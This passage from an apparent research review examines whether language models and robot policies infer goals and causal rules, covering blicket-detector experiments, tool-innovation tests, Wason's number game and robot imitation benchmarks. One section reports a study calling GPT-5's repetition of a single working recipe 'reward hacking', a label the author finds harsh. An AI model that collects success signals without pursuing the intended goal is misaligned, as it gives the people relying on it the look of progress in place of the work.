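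There is good evidence that these models represent what the sender wants, and weaker evidence about how they use that information. This makes failures in conversation ambiguous. A model that criticises the birdhouse may have failed to represent what the sender wanted, or it may have represented it and still produced a habitual reply.

### Would any of these count as a goal?

A function vector resembles a goal representation in one way, because it stays the same while the words it leads to change with the input. But it encodes an operation, such as "give the opposite", and would be just as useful to a system that followed the rule without representing its purpose.

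The planned "rabbit" is a better candidate for a goal because it represents a result that doesn't exist yet and changes the steps leading up to it. But it is a very small goal, and Claude did not get it by watching someone else try to reach it. Kwon's probe detects another person's goal, but the model can represent that goal without pursuing it. A toddler who pulls the dumbbell apart takes the goal from the adult's failed attempt and then achieves it.

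Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, tested for goals more directly by giving Qwen2.5-Coder 32B programming jobs with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They looked for a state that appears before the model starts a step, leads to different code when the situation requires it, and lasts until the step is finished. They found one in the outputs of 122 attention heads. They could decode a correct description of a step from this state about 90% of the time, three tokens before the code for that step began. When they moved the state from a Python program into a C++ program, the model wrote C++ for the same step in up to 96% of cases.

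The model does not seem to keep this state as it writes. Passing information to a later token uses up a layer, and there are too few layers to carry a goal through a long piece of code. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with what it has written and works out what remains. When they made a broader set of 250 heads read another prompt's instructions halfway through, the model switched to that prompt's next step about 94% of the time. Some theories of human memory also hold that people retrieve goals when they need them, so a model that rereads its instructions could still have a goal.

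In these jobs the prompt stated every step, so the model had nothing to infer. Sen Sharma and colleagues applied their method to prompts that contained only examples. Across 39 tasks, the method identified the rule behind the examples 36% of the time. It did well with opposites and badly with translation. The translation result may reflect a limit of the method, since models can translate from examples.

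Models of the size studied did not reliably persist when something got in the way of a step, unlike Meltzoff's toddlers, who pulled harder when their own hands slipped.

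## Can models work out a causal rule that nobody has told them?

An imitator who knows someone's goal still needs to know what would cause it to happen. Language models can recite many causes because people have written them down, so testing whether a model can discover a cause for itself requires one that nobody has described. Yiu and colleagues tested this in two ways, with everyday objects put to unusual uses and with an invented machine.

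### Drawing a circle with a teapot

In one problem from the tool experiment, participants had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The teapot works because its round bottom can be traced, while the ruler goes with a compass but doesn't help draw a circle. The researchers gave such problems to 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five language models. Because the order of the options sometimes changed a model's answer, they gave each model every problem in all six orders. In a second task, participants said which object went best with the missing tool.

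| Participants | Picked the object that would do the job | Picked the object that goes with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 95.7% | 84.9% |
| Children | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4 | 75.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.9% | 73.1% |
| Claude | 58.2% | 69.9% |
| FLAN-T5 | 45.7% | 74.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 8.9% | 59.9% |

The last model in the table picked the useful object far less often than the 33% expected from guessing, and evidently chose the ruler instead. A system that relies on which words tend to occur together would probably make this choice. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough to discover new uses for tools.

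The evidence is much weaker for GPT-4, which scored 9.3 percentage points below the children. The standard errors, which measure how much such averages tend to vary by chance, were 3.17 points for the children and 4.27 for GPT-4. The standard error of the difference is therefore

$$\sqrt{3.17^2 + 4.27^2} \approx 5.3$$

The gap is less than two standard errors, which is the usual minimum for treating a difference as real. GPT-4 did do worse than the adults, by about 4.5 standard errors.

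The second task, which the paper labels "imitation", measures association. Choosing the teapot isn't clearly innovation either, because people have written about tracing cups and plates to draw circles, so a model could pick the teapot from memory.

The scores are also out of date. They rose from 9% with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in November 2022, to 76% with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Tests with the invented machine are a much better record of what later models can do.

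### The blicket detector

A blicket detector is a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Nobody can tell which objects are blickets by looking at them. The psychologists Gopnik and Sobel introduced the machine in 2000, using a made-up word so that children couldn't rely on anything they had already heard.

The machine can follow an any-blicket (disjunctive) rule, where one blicket is enough to switch it on, or an all-blickets (conjunctive) rule, where every blicket has to be on the machine at once. A belief about which kind of rule the machine follows is a causal overhypothesis. It affects what a learner tries and how the learner interprets the results, though it doesn't identify the blickets.

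Suppose there are four blocks, A to D. Any set of them could be the blickets, which gives 16 possibilities (including no blickets at all). Each could go with either kind of rule, so the learner starts with 32 explanations and crosses out those that a test contradicts.

| Blocks on the machine | Result | Explanations left |
|---|---|---|
| None tried yet | | 32 |
| A | Off | 22 |
| B | Off | 17 |
| A and B | On | 1 |

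The third test shows that A and B are the blickets and that the machine needs both. If one blicket were enough, A or B would already have worked alone. If C or D were also necessary, the machine would have stayed off.

Researchers measure a test by its information gain, log₂(explanations before / explanations after). The first test in the table yields about 0.5 bits and the third about 4.1. A learner who assumes that one blicket is enough might give up after the single blocks fail and never try the pair.

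In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children freely explored a virtual detector while researchers recorded what they tried. Yiu and colleagues report that even 4-year-olds worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to switch the detector on. Lucas and others had earlier found that children given good evidence learn both kinds of rule equally well, whether the detector needs one blicket or more than one, while adults tend to assume that one is enough.

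### Early models and the bright blue wig

GPT-3 could handle the simplest version, which requires little more than repeating what the model was told. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, told it that object A had switched the machine on and object B had not, and it correctly answered that only A was a blicket.

Eliza Kosoy's group at Berkeley set a harder problem in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022). In some prompts, the group gave examples showing that a striped machine needed all its blickets and a dotted machine needed only one. It then described what happened on a new checkerboard machine, and asked which objects were blickets and which old machine the new one resembled. Yiu and colleagues report that the language models they tried, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, did not find the right overhypotheses.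 Systems that learned by behaviour cloning or from reward also struggled, even after far more training than any child gets.

In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues tested LaMDA on twelve experiments from developmental psychology, ten times each, and scored its answers from 0 to 5. LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral understanding but only 1.34 on causal reasoning, and around 1 or less on the blicket tasks. When it began citing published blicket papers, the researchers changed the word to "Zerpda", and LaMDA then confidently identified the Zerpda as a bright blue wig.

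One result suggests that LaMDA relied on familiar kinds of cause. In a task about a machine with gears, it scored 3.42 when one gear pushed another and 2.02 when the machine worked only if both pushed against each other. Children accept either arrangement if the evidence supports it. LaMDA had not been trained on human ratings, which Kosoy and colleagues consider an advantage for the test because such training might simply remove the most obvious mistakes. The low scores therefore come from a system much closer to a pure text predictor than the chatbots people use are.

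Dhole (2026) considers written versions of tasks like these trivial for the leading models, though *BABYREASONINGBENCH* tests only two tiny models trained mainly on language suited to children. On eleven multiple-choice blicket questions, they answered seven and eight correctly. On another set about causal structure, the model with less training data got nine of eleven right and the one with more got two, so scores on such small sets mean little.

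### Reasoning like an adult

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) let models experiment instead of giving them a finished record. They turned the detector into a text game with four or eight objects. A model could put an object on the detector, take one off, look at the room or stop, and at the end it had to say which objects were blickets and how the detector worked. The researchers tested GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models and several smaller ones.

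The models reliably learned any-blicket rules but often missed all-blickets rules, even when the evidence for them was as good or better. The bias appeared across model families and sizes, whether or not the prompt told the model to plan or reflect before acting. The models did worse when there were more objects. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the models' conclusions resembled those of adults, not children.

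GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have inherited the bias from text that adults wrote. In Bayesian terms, the models' prior gives all-blickets rules too little weight. To correct this, the researchers had a model propose explanations until it had a varied list, removed duplicates and treated everything on the list as equally likely. Even if the model proposed an any-blicket rule nine times out of ten, that rule would get the same weight as an all-blickets rule proposed once. The model then chose tests that would eliminate as many explanations as possible.

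With enough explanations on the list, the models did as well on all-blickets rules as on any-blicket rules. So they could generate and test the less familiar rule, but had been giving it too little weight. The method can't help if the model never generates the right explanation.

Models don't always reason about causes as adults do. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares more than 20 models with people on 11 problems in which two causes can produce the same effect. If the grass is wet and you learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes a less likely explanation, but people usually don't lower their estimate of rain enough. Most of the models followed the rules of probability more strictly and did not show this bias. People seemed to allow for causes that the problem hadn't mentioned, which is often sensible outside an experiment.

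### Adults and models at the same machine

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults and models the same game, in which two of four objects were causes. They called the causes "nexioms" so that knowing the published blicket experiments would help less. Some of the adults chose their own tests and stopped when they liked. Each of six models played 24 games under each kind of rule. A player succeeded only by naming exactly the right objects and the right rule.

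| Player | Solved, all-blickets rule | Solved, any-blicket rule | Average tests in solved all-blickets games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 12.0 |

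GPT-5 solved 92% of the harder games and the adults 67%. GPT-5 played six arrangements of the blickets four times each, with settings that make a model's answers vary little, so its 24 games provide less evidence than games played by 24 different people would. But it had no trouble with a kind of rule that most models had failed to work out a year earlier. The other five models still did much worse on all-blickets rules.

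Samiei and colleagues put more weight on the finding that even strong models generally fell short of the "top" humans. But they defined this group as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten it. They also conclude that models don't consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but the models could choose in all 288 of their games, so there were no games without that choice to compare them with.

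There was such a comparison for people, in which another 102 adults watched the tests that the first group had chosen and saw the results. Under the all-blickets rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests named exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched. A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% of them succeeded, perhaps because the mismatch confused them.

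This makes the 2023 comparison between models and children look less fair. The children had chosen their own tests, while the models read a description of what the children did, which put the models in the position of the adults who only watched. In the study of children exploring a virtual detector, the researchers also avoided asking the children which kind of rule applied, because young children find that question hard to answer. The models were asked it in some of their prompts. Neither difference explains the blue wig, but both would have widened the gap between models and children.

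### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

A model that chooses its own tests can still choose ones that teach it little. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, studied this with a number game that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and must find the hidden rule they follow by proposing other triples and being told whether each one fits.

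Suppose the player guesses "even numbers going up by two" and the real rule is "any increasing numbers". Every triple that fits the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, will get a yes, so testing these triples can't reveal the mistake. Trying 1, 5, 20 would reveal it, because that triple breaks the guessed rule and still gets a yes. People tend to test triples that fit their guess, which is one form of confirmation bias. This habit can still expose a wrong guess if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, because a triple that fits the guess could then get a no.

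The researchers had eleven models each play 80 games of up to 45 turns, counting the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. All of them made more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that contradicted it. They found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, with Qwen3-8B without reasoning the lowest and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Models that tested against their own guess more often tended to find the rule more often.

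Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that help people. One tells the player to propose a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect, and the other asks for two complementary rules instead of one. The paper's headline result is that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but its detailed results show that these figures match only the six models that reasoned before answering. For the other five, success rose from 19% to 25% with the first instruction and fell from 19% to 13% with the second.

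Confirmation bias doesn't fully explain these scores. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, even though the model then ran far fewer tests against its own guess. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by letting the model think of better rules.

In a blicket version of the game, Qwen3-32B with reasoning solved 57% of 192 problems, and 86% when told to think in opposites. These problems included a third kind of rule, under which adding another blicket could switch the machine off again. The scoring was lenient, because a problem counted as solved if any of up to 45 guesses was correct. With four objects and three kinds of rule, there are only 48 possible answers, so 45 random guesses would include the right one about 61% of the time. The game with eight objects has 768 possible answers, so random guessing is much less likely to succeed.

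The researchers collected tests that Qwen3 models had made in the number game while following the opposites instruction, then trained the same models to reproduce those tests without the instruction. The models then did better at the blicket game too, though not as well as with the instruction itself. As in Lampinen's experiments, a system that copied a method of investigation could use it on a problem with different answers.

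### When the rule changes without warning

In most of these games, the instructions or the final questions name the possible kinds of rule, so the player has less to discover than a child with an unfamiliar machine. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) included rules that the instructions didn't mention. The researchers work at the company Amigo AI and were testing extra software they had designed around Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main series had 1,085 trials.

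Claude was right every time on ordinary any-blicket and all-blickets rules, with or without the extra software, so the researchers made the rule change partway through without announcing it. For example, the machine might need A and B together until it had lit up a set number of times, after which only C would work.

Claude alone coped well with this. It kept testing after the change in 81 games and found the new rule in 79 of them. Alderete and colleagues write that no system anyone had evaluated could revise its set of possible explanations when that set proved inadequate. Their results for Claude alone seem to contradict this, because its instructions did not include a changing rule among the possibilities.

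They then made the new rule harder, so that the machine needed C, D and E together. They compared Claude alone with two versions that had more support. One had a chart of steps to follow, from trying single objects to checking the final answer. The other also had a monitor, which used a second model to look for signs that a rule had stopped working.

| Version | Right, if it kept testing after the change | Answered at the moment of the change | Right overall |
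|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 22 of 30 (73%) | 7 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| With the chart | 31 of 33 (94%) | 14 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| With the chart and monitor | 41 of 43 (95%) | 3 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

The chart helped Claude find the three blickets, but it also led Claude to trigger the change more often and then answer before running another test. That answer counted as wrong, although Claude had seen nothing to contradict it. The monitor fixed this problem, largely by alerting Claude that the rule appeared to have changed. The researchers had written that idea into the software, so this part of the result doesn't show that a model can think of a new kind of rule. They also chose the measure in the second column after seeing early results, and the chart's advantage on it is only moderately certain (*p* = 0.038).

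In all eight of the mistakes that Claude made alone, it had noticed that A and B no longer worked but called all five objects blickets. Putting all five on the machine does switch it on, so Claude had found a cause but hadn't removed the parts that didn't matter. Many of the preschoolers in Buchsbaum's experiment did much the same when they repeated a whole successful sequence.

Claude had more trouble when the order of the objects mattered. It solved 20% of those games, and 30% with the full set of extra software, a difference that could easily be chance. The instructions hadn't mentioned this kind of rule either, so Claude's success with changing rules doesn't extend to every unfamiliar kind.

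### Choosing what to find out

When a child plays with a new machine, often nobody sets the task. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared what people and models choose to learn when they are similarly free. In the study's game, the player picks one of six potions and tries to brew it by adding two or four ingredients in the right order. Some recipes share parts. After 144 free turns, the player takes a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones whose recipes can be worked out from the old ones.

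The 175 people succeeded in brewing the potion they had chosen on 40% of turns and got 64% right on the six familiar potions in the test. They tended to work through different potions, then repeat the cycle as if practising. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the free turns but did worse in the test, because they found a recipe that worked and kept repeating it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly every recipe, and its choices of potion were closer to people's.

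Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition as reward hacking, meaning that a system collects success signals without achieving the intended goal. That seems a little harsh, because nobody had told the players to learn all the recipes or warned them about the test. Still, people collected knowledge they had no immediate use for and GPT-5 mostly did not, which shows a difference in curiosity, or at least in behaviour that looks like it.

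GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. Prompting it to reason made the drop between the free turns and the test smaller, but it still chose potions in much the same way. The researchers also tested the newer GPT-5.4 on the same screen that people had used and reached the same conclusions.

They also found that no model tried ingredients as systematically as people did. But their measure only counts testing the ingredients in the order they appear on the screen, so a model that was just as methodical in another order would score badly.

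### Can a model innovate?

Yiu made a stronger claim than the 2023 paper did in a release about it from the Association for Psychological Science, *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*. She said that models "cannot expand, create, change, abandon, evaluate, and improve on conventional wisdom" as a young human can.

Discoveries since 2023 refute this as a general claim. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a larger set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with no three in a line, than mathematicians had known. In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. In both systems a language model proposed programs, and ordinary software ran them and kept the best. The credit therefore doesn't belong to the model alone, but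 neither system could have copied its result from earlier text.

Yiu and colleagues could respond with a narrower definition of innovation. They describe it as producing new knowledge or skill "through contact with a changing world", which would exclude most mathematics, whether people or models did it.

The narrower claim is still worth testing, and the mathematical discoveries are only indirect evidence about it. Whether an algorithm works follows from definitions that the model already has, and a program can check the result. But thought alone can't reveal whether block A is a blicket, so even a clever learner who has run no tests can't rule out any of the 32 explanations. The ability to think of unusual explanations and work out what each one implies does carry over from mathematics, and models lacked that ability when they overlooked all-blickets rules.

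The detector games provide more direct evidence. The researchers chose the blickets afresh, so GPT-5 and Claude could not have learned from any text which objects were blickets, and the models found them by intervening. Debugging software is a less artificial case. If an agent changes a line of code, reruns the program and finds that it no longer crashes, it has intervened on a real system and may have found a cause that nobody had described.

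Physical causes are harder to find than the rule in a text game. The game lists the objects, reports every result correctly and hides only the rule, whereas a laboratory has faulty instruments and causes that nobody has thought to measure. *CausalGame*, a set of games in which AI agents design experiments, includes some of these difficulties through hidden biases and confounders, which are unseen causes that affect several things at once.

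When the right objects switched the blicket detector on only 70% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from a perfect score to 77%, and the extra software didn't help. Two-year-olds in Waismeyer's experiment could pick the better of two unreliable blocks, but they had only two to choose from.

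## Do machines shown a demonstration carry its purpose into a new setting?

In the detector games, the machine and the objects existed only as text. Robots allow a closer comparison with Meltzoff's toddlers, because a robot can watch a person do something and then has to do it with its own objects. Many recent robots also run on models related to those behind chatbots, so experiments with them can test whether what such models have learned about goals and causes can guide an action.

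### From pictures and words to movements

The program that controls a robot is called a policy. It receives camera images *I*, usually an instruction *ℓ*, and the positions of the robot's joints *q*, and it gives a probability to each possible series of the next *H* movements:

$$\pi(a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1} \mid I_t, \ell, q_t)$$

Developers often start with a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots that people steered by remote control. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys the resulting models. RT-2, the first of them, wrote each movement as text tokens, so it chose a movement the way a language model chooses a word. Most newer models have a separate part that starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a smooth stretch of movement.

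This is mostly behaviour cloning, but the learner starts with some information about kettles and cups, which it doesn't always use. Kadam and Parsa describe two policies, OpenVLA and π0, that succeeded more than 90% of the time on a simulated test called LIBERO. When researchers moved the objects slightly, both fell to 0%. In another version of the test, many policies largely ignored the instruction. They had probably learned movements that suited a familiar scene. Most policies also use only the current observation, partly because those with a longer memory can rely on misleading cues, like the brake light in the driving example.

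### Tea bags, tea leaves and matcha

LIBERO gives the robot an instruction but no demonstration. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested robots that watched a video of a person doing a task and then had to do it in their own scene, without being told how much that scene differed from the one in the video. The test had four levels of change, shown here for a person making tea with a tea bag.

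| Level | What the robot finds | What it can still reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Same scene | The tea bag, in the same place | The movement |
| Objects moved | The tea bag, somewhere else | The final position of each object |
| Different object of the same kind | Loose tea leaves | The task of making tea |
| Object used in another way | Matcha powder, which needs mixing | The purpose, a hot drink |

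In another example of the last level, the person fills a cup from a teapot, but the robot has only a tap. The robot needs to know that the goal is a full cup and that a tap can fill it too. It then has to work the tap, whereas in the teapot-and-compass task a model only had to name the right object.

The researchers collected more than 20,000 pairs of recordings, each showing a human doing a task and a robot doing the corresponding one. About 11,700 of the pairs used a real robot and 10,000 a simulated one. The pairs covered more than 50 tasks from homes, supermarkets, restaurants, warehouses, hospitals and laboratories.

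They tested nine models, which took in the video in three different ways:

- Four models, including π0.5, got a written caption. It stated the purpose of the task, where the objects were and what each arm did in turn, and a person checked every caption.
- XSkill and UniSkill turned the video into a code for the skills it showed, which they had learned from both human and robot recordings.
- ACT, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT got a summary of 256 numbers, computed from four frames of the video.

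The tests used five tasks from the training set and five left out of it. The researchers tried the models on the new tasks before and after fine-tuning them on ten robot demonstrations per task. Four of the nine models also controlled a real two-armed robot. Ten volunteers judged those trials by watching the human video beside two robot attempts, without knowing which models or what level the attempts came from. They marked each attempt as a success, a partial success or a failure, scored it from 0 to 10, and chose the better of the two. The figures below count only full successes.

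### How far success fell

The first five rows show the real robot's success on the new tasks after fine-tuning. The last two show the average of the same four models in the other conditions.

| | Same scene | Objects moved | Different object of the same kind | Object used in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 44% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| ACT | 37% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
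| Diffusion Policy | 33% | 37% | 29% | 25% |
| Average | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |
| Average, tasks from training | 54% | 55% | 54% | 39% |
| Average, new tasks without fine-tuning | 21% | 21% | 17% | 22% |

Average performance fell from 39% to 29% at the last level, so "collapses", the word Zhou and colleagues use in their abstract, is too strong. XSkill accounts for about two-thirds of the drop, and ACT did not change between the last two levels. On the tasks from training, however, XSkill lost only 6 points, while the other three models fell from about 51% to 33% on average. It is therefore hard to say that one way of taking in the video works better with a substitute object.

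Each model's figure comes from 75 trials, but those trials cover only five tasks, with one substitute object each. A single awkward substitute could have taken one task from an average score to zero, which would have lowered the overall figure from 39% to 31%, most of the observed drop.

In simulation, the fine-tuned models scored 58%, 55%, 37% and 54% across the four levels. They scored lowest on the third, where the researchers had also made the robot switch arms. The researchers attribute the recovery on the fourth level to their limited stock of simulated objects, because the robot could often handle a substitute much like the original. A real substitute has a different weight and shape and needs a different grip. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, part of the drop on the real robot may come from how hard the substitutes were to hold.

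The volunteers judged simulated trials too, and their scores recovered at the last level, as the automatic scores did. This counts against the possibility that the volunteers may also have been stricter when the robot had to do something that looked unlike the video.

The abstract also states that no model exceeded 13% on new tasks without fine-tuning, but this is true only in simulation. On the real robot, XSkill reached 29%, and 33% when trained on the largest set of tasks.

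### Had the robots practised with the substitute?

The models trained on 50 robot demonstrations for each level of each task, always with the same substitute. So on the training tasks, they had already seen the robot use the object they would be tested with. The fine-tuning data for the new tasks also covered every level equally. A robot that has trained with the tap can fill the cup by repeating the movements it learned, and needs the video only to identify the task.

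Meltzoff's toddlers had no such practice. The condition closest to theirs is in the last row of the table, where nobody had shown the robots how to do the task with their own arms. In that condition, the robots succeeded at least as often at the last level as at the first.

However, that isn't good evidence that the robots carried over the purpose. The training set included similar tasks, such as pouring from a cup and scanning a pill bottle, so a robot might already have learned a suitable movement. Scores of around 20% also have less room to fall. Still, the drop appeared only where the robots had practised with the substitute, so a failure to infer the purpose from the video is unlikely to explain all of it.

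To check whether the models used the video at all, Zhou and colleagues ran a simulation in which they replaced it with a video of an unrelated task and left the robot's scene unchanged. Diffusion Policy's success at the original task fell from 67% to zero, and ACT's fell from 81% to 30%. ACT presumably still succeeded in some trials because the objects in front of it gave the task away. Both models clearly relied on the video, but they could have used it only to identify the task, without learning from how the demonstrator did it.

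### Knowing the goal and still failing

The captions for π0.5 stated the purpose of each task, but the model succeeded in only 28% of trials at the last level, compared with 44% in an unchanged scene. So inferring the goal can't be the whole difficulty. Poor captions don't obviously explain the result either, since replacing them with descriptions written entirely by people changed π0.5's success on the training tasks by about one percentage point.

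But the captions also described the original objects and movements. A caption about lifting a teapot may hinder a robot that has only a tap. A fairer test of whether the goal is enough would give π0.5 a caption that states only the purpose.

To save computing time and keep the comparison fair, the researchers also froze the parts of each model that process images and language, and trained only the part that produces movements. The frozen parts might represent the goal of filling the cup, and even what taps do, while the newly trained part fails to use that information. Kwon found a similar gap between what a model represented about the sender of a message and how it replied. In early trials, unfreezing these parts improved models that used video and models that used captions by similar amounts, but the researchers give no figures.

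Many failures had nothing to do with goals. Grippers closed before they reached the object, a thin spoon slipped, and a mug didn't rise high enough to go on its rack. Without fine-tuning, π0.5's arms jittered, and it succeeded about 4% of the time. The failures in one task, putting a remote control back in its box, were more telling. Several models did this reasonably well at the first three levels. At the last level they could still pick up the remote, but they put it in the wrong place or let go before reaching the substitute container. They may have been copying the old movement, though letting go too early was common in other tasks too.

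Meltzoff could assume that 18-month-olds were able to pull on a dumbbell, since most children who saw one pulled apart did the same. To assume the same of robots, researchers would first need to test each policy on the substitute task with exact instructions, and count only the tasks it could do.

### Writing the intention down

Zhou and colleagues doubt that more data or a better movement module will be enough, and suggest explicit goal inference as one alternative. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling had already built such a system at MIT, described in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025). It learns from one to three demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot's arm.

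1. Software turns the camera images into a record of the objects and how they relate to one another, such as which spoon is in which cup.
2. A vision-language model proposes several intentions, each written as a short Python program. One might be to put the utensils upright in the pot, in order of size.
3. A planner, which is a conventional program that works out how a robot can reach a goal, scores each intention by how sensible the demonstration would have been for somebody who had it.
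4. The vision-language model sees the scores and what went wrong, and proposes better programs.
5. In a new scene, the robot runs the best program, and the planner works out new movements to suit the objects there.

The third step, a form of inverse planning, compares what the demonstrator did with other ways to reach the same goal. A detour counts as evidence of a further purpose only if a more direct route was available, as in Gergely's account of the forehead study.

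The planner also favours the more specific of two intentions when the demonstration fits both. Suppose someone puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright all the way. The person may have wanted it upright, or may have wanted it on the coaster and not cared how it got there. If a fraction *r* of the efficient ways to move the mug happen to keep it upright, then *K* such demonstrations change the odds to

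$$\frac{P(\text{wanted it upright} \mid D)}{P(\text{did not care} \mid D)} = \left(\frac{1}{r}\right)^{K} \frac{P(\text{wanted it upright})}{P(\text{did not care})}$$

where *D* stands for the demonstrations. With an invented *r* of 0.05 and even odds at the start, one demonstration makes it 20 times as likely that the person wanted the mug upright, and three make it 8,000 times as likely. The real system only approximates this, because it can't list every way to move a mug. It tries out large numbers of movements and counts how many meet the extra condition.

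### What the scoring adds

The first tests used 35 simulated tasks with coloured shapes on a flat surface. Some were fairly simple, such as moving all the red objects to the bottom-left corner. Others had conditions or an order, such as putting the largest triangle at the top right and then the other triangles at the bottom left. For comparison, the same vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not receive the planner's scores and could only revise its own answers. The table shows how often the inferred intention led to the right result in a new scene.

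| System | Simpler tasks, one demonstration | Simpler tasks, three demonstrations | Harder tasks, three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner's scores | 30% | 59% | 24% |
| Without them | 19% | 22% | 14% |

Two extra demonstrations almost doubled the full system's success on the simpler tasks but hardly helped the model alone. More evidence does little to help a system that can't evaluate it, which fits what Gelpí and colleagues found when GPT-4o tried to work out a diner's tastes.

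Zandonati and colleagues also showed the videos to 24 people, one of whom they later excluded, and asked them to describe each task in words. People made many mistakes. After three demonstrations, the system identified the task more often than people did after one. But it matched people overall only when it could give five answers and they could give one, a comparison that favors the system.

The team then tested the system on a real robot arm with four longer tasks, such as putting fruit in a bowl and then standing utensils upright in a cup. The test scenes had new objects, new layouts and extra clutter. From a single demonstration, the system inferred the right intention in three of the four tasks. Its plans succeeded in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the model never found the right intention, and its plans succeeded only by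 luck, 10% of the time.

The 57% is the share of plans that would work in a computer reconstruction of the scene, where the gripper never slips. When the real arm carried out the plans, missed and dropped objects caused most of the additional failures. The demonstrator had also used the robot's own arm, so the system never had to translate a human hand's movements into its own. For these reasons, the figure can't be compared with the success rates in the Imitator Game.

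The winning program fits Abel and Ho's description of a goal representation unusually well, because it leads to different actions when the scene changes. But engineers designed the system to have one, so its success doesn't show that a vision-language model forms a goal representation when it learns to imitate. The model itself supplied plausible intentions, and in the tests on the real arm it couldn't find the right one without help.

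Newer models may need less help. Kadam and Parsa note that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, general models from late 2026, control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running code. Google has not published how they do it.

### A mug that never reaches the coaster

The MIT system has not been tested on anything like the tap. Its planner can only pick things up, move them and put them down. On the real arm, its programs define goals by what is on, in or held by something else, so they cannot express the goal of a full cup of water. Zandonati and colleagues say the method would work with any actions the planner had, but somebody would first have to add pouring and turning a tap.

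The planner would also fail Meltzoff's test, because it gives zero probability to any intention that the demonstration didn't achieve. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then takes it away, the planner rules out the coaster as the goal. If an adult tried to pull apart a toy dumbbell and their hand slipped off three times, it would rule out pulling the toy apart. It can handle a mistake that the demonstrator later corrects, such as putting the mug down in the wrong place and then moving it to the coaster.

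Zandonati and colleagues call this a strong assumption and accept it because it makes the search much faster. Bayes' rule doesn't require it, and the dumbbell calculation counted each slip as evidence for the goal. To use slips this way, the planner would have to estimate how often people fail at each thing they might be trying to do, and what their failures look like.
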